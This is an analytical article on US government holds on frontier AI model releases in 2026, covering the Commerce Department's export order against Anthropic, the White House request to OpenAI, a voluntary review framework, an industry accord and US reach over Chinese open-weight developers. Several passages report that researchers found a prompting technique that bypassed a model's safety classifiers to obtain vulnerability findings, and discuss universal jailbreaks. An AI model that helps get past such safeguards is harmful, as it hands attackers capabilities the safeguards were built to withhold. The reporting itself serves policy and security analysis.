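# US holds on frontier AI releases: whether they can bind only some developers, and how far US authority reaches DeepSeek and Zhipu

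## Release holds, open weights and the events of 2026

A release hold delays the release of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model or limits who may use it. The developer may choose the hold, or a government may request or order it. Holds mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In June 2026 the US government ordered one American developer, Anthropic, to restrict two of its models and asked another, OpenAI, to limit one of its own. During the same weeks, Chinese developers kept publishing models that anyone can download.

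Officials were worried about computer security because the newest models had become very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker in, and at writing exploits, the code that uses those flaws. A hospital or bank can use such a model to find and repair its own weak points, but a criminal can use the same model to find them first. The limited releases of 2026 were largely attempts to give defenders a head start.

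### Closed and open-weight release

A model consists of weights, which are the numbers set during training, and an architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those numbers. Anyone who has both can run the model on any computer that is large enough.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself. People use the model through an app or a website, and their programs use it through an API. Every request goes to computers run by the developer or a licensed host such as Amazon Web Services, and only the answer comes back. The developer therefore keeps control after release. It can close an account, add or replace a filter, or shut the model off.

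Anthropic did several of these things in June. It ran its model Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got past these safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched the model off for everybody under a government order, trained a new classifier against the technique, and switched the model back on once the government had lifted the order. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Users didn't have to install anything and couldn't keep the old version.

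Even so, withdrawing a closed model only stops future requests, and anyone who has already obtained a list of vulnerabilities from it still has that list.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files online. Anyone may download them, run them on their own hardware and, if the licence allows, change them and build products on them. (Many people call such models "open source", though developers often keep the training data and training code private.) Once the files are out, neither the company nor a government can take them back, as the newspaper Dawn explained in the summer. A downloaded copy needs no connection to the developer, so it keeps working even if the developer deletes the original. The developer may publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

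The filters a company places around its online service do not necessarily carry over to a copy that somebody runs elsewhere. *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, makes this point to explain why a chatbot's good behaviour is poor evidence about the risk of publishing its weights.

A government can impose a hold on a closed model at any time and exempt some customers, but a hold on open weights has to come before publication. After that, the government can still regulate the people who host or use the copies, though this is harder.

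### Holds by choice, by request and by order

In April Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who would get the model for defensive use: launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities. The company was discussing the model's cyber skills with US officials at the time, but it presented the restriction as its own decision.

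OpenAI's hold on GPT-5.6 began with a request from the White House, which wanted the model to go only to a small number of partners with government approval, according to an unnamed source cited in Hadas Gold's CNN article *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and said it planned a general release in the coming weeks.

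Two weeks earlier, the government had given Anthropic an order rather than a request. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

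Dawn described what happened to both companies as "de facto bans". A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in the last days of June would have had trouble telling a request from an order. The difference lies in what could have happened to the developer if it had refused.

### The events in order

All dates are in 2026.

- April 7: Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and keeps it from the public.
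- June 2: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026); it provides for a voluntary government review of some models before release.
- June 12: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are three days old, from all foreign nationals.
- Around the same time: The Chinese developer Zhipu publishes the weights of its model GLM-5.2.
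- June 25–26: News of the White House request to OpenAI comes out, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.
- June 30: The Commerce Department has by now lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returns to the public the next day.
- July 9: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, on the date that it had announced according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.
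- September 29: President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported.
- November 19: A US rule on overseas computing takes effect, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes; it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
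- December 3: The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It became widely known outside China in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. As Inc. Russia noted, the licence allows commercial use and modification, so businesses could install R1 on their own machines and cloud companies could sell access to it independently of DeepSeek. DeepSeek also runs its models itself, through a website and an API. By the summer of 2026, according to Dawn, it led by a clear margin on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. TechNode's *DeepSeek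 sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company's December policy keeps open publication but attaches safety conditions to it.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, in 2019. Its models are called GLM. The AI analyst Andrew Curran, quoted in the newspaper Dawn, described GLM-5.2 as free to download, fine-tune (train further for one's own purposes) and run on a company's own servers. Dawn also reported that the model performed nearly as well as the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks. This is some evidence of how small the gap had become, but weaker evidence about the cyber skills that had alarmed Washington, since the gap on a particular task can be larger or smaller than the gap on general tests.

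### The American bodies involved

No single agency is in charge of AI releases in the United States. Gold reported that the developers were confused in June about who was directing policy, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

Of the bodies that took part, Commerce has the strongest legal instrument, because it runs export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS can block a particular export unless the exporter has a licence. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence.

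Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent the letter to Anthropic, according to Martijn Rasser's (2026) *War on the Rocks* essay, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Lutnick also set the terms for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, Shakeel Sobhan (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter seen by Reuters. After the order was lifted, Anthropic therefore had obligations that its competitors had not taken on in the same way.

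The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of Commerce, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models but has no power of its own to stop a release. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations and lists pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of which are American or American-owned. He puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. In the Anthropic affair, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

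The executive order of June 2 made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models. These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified benchmarking. The designation does not by itself require anyone to delay a release, but a developer that joins the voluntary framework can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.

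The Treasury shares the design of the tests and the framework with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending civilian government networks. It also leads a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Its influence went beyond these tasks. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Commerce acted within about a day. When the rule on overseas computing came out in November, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had written it and directed its release. But the rule's licence requirement is part of the EAR, and BIS issues or refuses the licences.

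The White House can direct agencies, within the law, and make requests of companies. TechSpot (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, said the request to OpenAI arose from concerns raised by two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI agreed, though Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

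### The two questions

The June 12 order named one company. Anthropic later repeated the test that led to the order, which asked a model to demonstrate how to exploit a single vulnerability, on other models. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the test covers one narrow technique, so it does not establish that the other models were as dangerous as Fable 5 overall. But if the result is right, the ability that prompted the order was also available from a competitor that the order did not bind and from a developer in China.

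This raises two questions. Can a hold on a model's release, whether requested or ordered, apply to only one company, in law and in practice? And what can US authorities do about foreign developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and about their models that are already public?

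## When a request to hold a model binds the developer

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. The company and the White House both call their dealings voluntary, and officials have used the same word for a secret review framework and a signed accord. To find out what the word means in each case, it helps to ask whether the company may lawfully refuse, what happens to it if it does, and whether a court or an agency could act on a refusal or a promise.

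The answers can differ. A company may be free to decline a testing programme and still expect an agency to respond with another power it already has. A chief executive may also publicly sign a promise that nobody can enforce.

### The executive order of June 2

Officials argued for weeks over whether to make government review compulsory. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, they considered requiring government approval of new AI systems, and an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. President Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May because he disliked parts of the text. The version he signed in June makes participation voluntary and caps the review at 30 days.

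Section 3, the part that concerns developers, begins in 3(a) with the classified threshold for covered frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because of the secrecy, developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually could with a federal standard.

Under 3(b), several agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

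Under the order published by the White House, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, and the public release comes later. Business Standard, like much of the press, instead describes the 30 days as running up to the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that went through every stage could keep it from ordinary customers for much longer than a month.

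Clause 3(c) contains the assurance that the industry wanted, which is that nothing in the section shall be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents anyone from treating section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Agencies keep the powers that Congress has given them elsewhere, as section 5(a) confirms, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House omitted the words "in this section" from its summary of the clause, which makes the assurance look general. It also promised there that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

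A developer may refuse to take part, and the order attaches no penalty to refusing. But if officials began to treat the framework as a licence, the developer could not sue under clause 3(c), because section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable against the government. Ropes & Gray expected developers to face pressure to join anyway, because voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become a standard of care, the conduct that others expect of a responsible company. Those who stay out, it said, may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation.

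### The hold on GPT-5.6

The framework did not exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to around 20 companies at launch.

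Two White House offices made the request, but the Commerce Department was also involved. Altman spoke to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on Wednesday, June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Axios article, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, describes the request as the US government's first to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

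Accounts of what OpenAI agreed to differ slightly. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said the company was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman had put it more bluntly in a memo to staff, obtained by The Information, which said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list and received feedback on it, and that they could not share details of how the White House was approving names. Sharing a list differs from asking for approval only if officials object to a name and the company serves that customer anyway.

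OpenAI publicly criticized the arrangement. It wrote that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and that it was going along with it because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman posted that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

His post does not fully match the announcement, in which OpenAI also gave its own reasons for going slowly. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack without help. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. It added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased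 release. So OpenAI might have staged the release to some degree without being asked, though it probably would not have limited it to 20 customers that officials had vetted.

The hold lasted thirteen days. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced the public release that night.

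A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This may well be right as a matter of law, since no public document obliged OpenAI to wait. But it does not explain why officials were giving feedback on a customer list, or why Lutnick was asking whether the government had approved the model. The source and the official could both be telling the truth if OpenAI was waiting for permission it did not legally need.

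Vetting extended beyond GPT-5.6. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously made that choice themselves. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval, while the White House still called participation voluntary.

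### The framework of August

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The White House does not plan to publish the text, so outsiders have learned its terms, and who accepted them, mainly from people who were briefed.

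Those people described a narrower scheme than the one in Trump's executive order, which makes coverage depend on cyber capabilities and has no exception for open weights. The framework covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" in capability and pose a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

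If the reports are right that the framework excludes open models, a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. The framework also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

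A company that takes part is to hand over a model that is close to ready for launch. During the review, it must keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and its own employees would have limited access. AI companies use unreleased models in their own work, so a month of restricted access could slow research as well as sales.

A company may decline to take part. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, asked how the administration would enforce a voluntary process. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and said of Chinese developers that "China doesn't care about that." The framework therefore gives the government some leverage over a company that sells to federal agencies or needs export licences, but very little over one that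 does neither.

The secrecy makes it hard to say more about the framework's legal effect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies not involved in the framework cannot tell whether they are complying, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The companies involved also had doubts. Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that its sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One source described the working definition as the government telling developers that they know a new frontier model when they are making one.

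### The request about British testers

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The British government set up the institute in 2023, and leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release. The US was therefore asking two companies to suspend a voluntary arrangement with an ally.

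The stated reason for the request was security, as the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before developers shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The dispute was about which government sees a model first, and Britain was not permanently excluded. In July, the institute had evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models.

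Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, and announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model while the company worked with the government on wider access. OpenAI declined to comment.

Both companies were free to refuse, but Anthropic had more to lose. If it turned down a request about a future model, officials could claim that it was breaking its June promise to cooperate, and the Commerce Department could restore the export controls. OpenAI faced no such condition. The same request can therefore put more pressure on one company than on another.

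### Who has agreed to testing by CAISI

CAISI's testing agreements predate the June order and have clearer terms. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI.

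NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, including in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them. NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions neither a power to delay a release nor a penalty for leaving an agreement.

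Meta and Nvidia are not on that list. NIST gives no reason, so their absence is not evidence that either company refused. Meta later attended the August 4 meeting, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord and called it a significant positive step. Neither the meeting nor the accord obliges Meta to give CAISI a model.

| Company | CAISI testing agreement | August 4 framework meeting | September 29 accord |
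|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Attended | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Attended | Signed |
| Google | Yes, announced May 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Attended | Signed |
| xAI | Yes, announced May 2026 | Not named in reports | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes, announced May 2026 | Attended | Chief executive present, did not sign |
| Meta | Not named | Attended | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not named | Attended | Signed |

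### The White House accord of September 29

The accord is one page long. Besides Zuckerberg, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

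The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for signs that they are breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Meta could satisfy the third layer by hiring a private firm, without dealing with CAISI.

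None of the four layers concerns when a company may release a model or to whom. The accord is therefore not a release hold, although an auditor's bad report could lead a board to order one.

The accord has no legal force, so Trump's description of it as "morally binding" is fair. The signatories wrote that they would keep to it whether or not the law required it, and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. A company that publicly claimed to have an auditor but had none might face a consumer-protection complaint for deceiving its customers. That would punish the false claim without making the accord itself enforceable.

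On December 3, administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and set dates for their commitments. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. Journalists and shareholders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but a company that misses one has broken no law.

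### When there is a threat behind the request

American courts have long recognised that an official can coerce somebody without issuing an order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The commission argued that it had only given advice, since it could not punish anyone itself. The Supreme Court looked at what had happened in practice and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

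In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. It held that officials may criticise and persuade but may not use threats of official action to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from threat, courts consider the official's language, whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences.

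*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, shows how hard such a case can be to bring. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms into removing posts. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. The plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that they were likely to be harmed this way again.

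The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, applies the same reasoning to AI, but as a political argument rather than a legal one. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that the order to Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed it before agreeing to hold GPT-5.6. The White House asked OpenAI for the hold less than two weeks after the order, while Anthropic's best models were still restricted. The Commerce Secretary who had imposed those restrictions was speaking to Altman in person.

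An Axios source gave a different account, saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models offline. According to the source, the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and the government would have treated any similarly capable model the same way. The month of previews supports the claim that OpenAI was already cooperating.

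But cooperation on previews does not explain the terms. OpenAI had shown the model to officials freely, and it was still surprised when they wanted to vet each customer. Its reason for accepting was a "path to broader availability", which it would not have needed if it believed it could release the model to everyone that day without repercussions. OpenAI seems to have judged that refusing would delay the general release further, and the treatment of Anthropic gave it good reason to think so.

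That is enough to doubt that the hold was voluntary in the ordinary sense, but it would probably not be enough in court. Lutnick clearly had regulatory authority, and he had just used it on a comparable model. The other considerations from *Vullo* are weaker. No report describes an official threatening OpenAI with an export order, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI contrasted its situation with Anthropic's by calling its own voluntary. Action against one company may frighten the next, but a judge would want evidence of something an official said or did to OpenAI.

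The precedents are also hard to apply to model releases because all three concern speech. Regulators in other fields often tell a company that they will use a lawful power unless it changes its behaviour, and courts usually accept this as ordinary bargaining. A developer relying on *Bantam Books* would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model, or selling access to one, is protected expression.

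OpenAI had little reason to try, since its hold ended after thirteen days. A customer left off the list would have had more reason to complain but would have faced the obstacle in *Murthy*. Altman's memo would help such a customer, because in it he attributes the approvals directly to the government. The government could respond by citing OpenAI's announcement, in which the company gave its uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release.

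Critics of the process told Roytburg and Nolan that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal, which left the government free to favour one company over another. An export-control order at least states its legal basis, which the company's lawyers can dispute, whereas OpenAI had only a request, some meetings and feedback on a list of names.

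## The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions, threatened penalties and took effect the evening it arrived. BIS had used such letters for years to stop particular sales of chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

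### How an "is informed" letter works

Under the EAR, BIS keeps a list of sensitive products and the countries to which exporting each one requires a licence. Part 744 of the EAR also restricts certain uses and users, even when the product is not listed. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter under Part 744.

The provision he cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, sets out the procedure. BIS first concludes that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching military-intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. It then informs the exporter, either individually or through the Federal Register. The exporter then needs a licence for the exports described in the notice, and officials review applications with a presumption that they will refuse them. An exporter that ships without a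 licence breaks the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, and risks civil and criminal penalties.

An individual notice binds only its addressee because the duty begins only when BIS informs somebody of it. A rival that sells an equivalent product has received no notice, so it needs no licence under that paragraph. However, section 744.22 also forbids anyone to export an item that they know is meant for military intelligence in the named countries. Section 4819 of the same statute makes it unlawful to aid a violation, so a cloud company that knowingly supplied Fable 5 to foreign customers could have been liable without receiving a letter. To hold back an OpenAI or Google model, BIS would have needed another letter or a published rule.

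These letters let the government act quickly and privately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government does not publish them and has used them fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching specific Chinese buyers. Public restrictions often follow. The usual letter binds one exporter and concerns particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic also bound one exporter, but it covered every foreign buyer.

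### What the letter required

Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to get an individual licence, until further notice, before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Re-exporting means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer means passing it to a new user or use within the same foreign country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers companies not incorporated in the United States.

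The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country, so a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence, just as a customer in Paris did.

The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use both models, but in practice Anthropic could not serve them without also serving foreigners. An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship, and an American business may have employees of many nationalities using one account or build the model into a product that strangers use. A nationality check alone would not have been enough, because the words "any destination" seem to cover an American who opens the model while travelling abroad. Anthropic also could not realistically have applied for individual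 licences for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order's burden visible to American customers. But Anthropic faced a possible criminal penalty and had no time to build a list of verified users, so it is hard to see how it could safely have restricted access more narrowly that evening.

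### The government's reasons and the earlier testing

Lutnick's formal reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

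An administration official told Axios that after Amazon's researchers reported the safeguard flaw, the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which the official thought could happen within weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

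These reasons support different measures. A risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a reason to restrict those users and anyone who might be acting for them. If agencies need time to repair their systems, that is a reason to keep the model from everyone, because an American criminal could attack those systems too. The letter restricted only exports, including deemed exports. But Anthropic could not separate the restricted users from the rest, so officials got the general pause they had asked for earlier without success.

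Anthropic objected that the government had already had a chance to examine the safeguards. It said that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic had warned at release that narrower bypasses would probably exist, and it argued that if the government recalled models across the industry over such bypasses, nearly every new release would stop.

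One unnamed person close to Anthropic went further and told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. CAISI has no formal power to approve a release, but officials may have said they had no objection, which Anthropic could reasonably have taken as permission. Either way, prior testing gave Anthropic no legal protection against the letter it received three days after launch, and it would not protect other developers either.

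On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, Dawn reported. They asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Many of the signers were the kind of defenders that limited releases are supposed to help.

### The partial release and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for Anthropic's foreign employees, organisations listed in an annex, and those organisations' foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described those on the list as American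 organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes sense as a way to control who has access, though it seems the wrong way round if the aim was to restrict the more dangerous model first. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a short list of known organisations, but it had built Fable 5 for the general public.

The second letter also showed how far Lutnick thought his authority reached. He would not have needed to exempt the foreign employees of an American hospital or bank unless he believed their use of the model required a licence.

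On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, ending the order after eighteen days. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that exports and deemed exports of either model no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick attributed the change to a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and made the commitments on security and cooperation that Lutnick wanted.

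Public access to Fable 5 began to return on July 1, but not everyone waiting for Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to US organisations and would coordinate with the government before expanding access to other domestic and international partners (MLex, 2026). Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give a British or Japanese partner access, it was still waiting for the government's agreement, much as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6 that same week.

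### Whether a model is controlled technology

Lutnick did not publish his legal reasoning, so lawyers have reconstructed it from the letter. The order is valid as written only if a model is something that export law controls, a foreign person who uses it receives a "release" of it, and that release counts as an export. The provisions he cited must also allow a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

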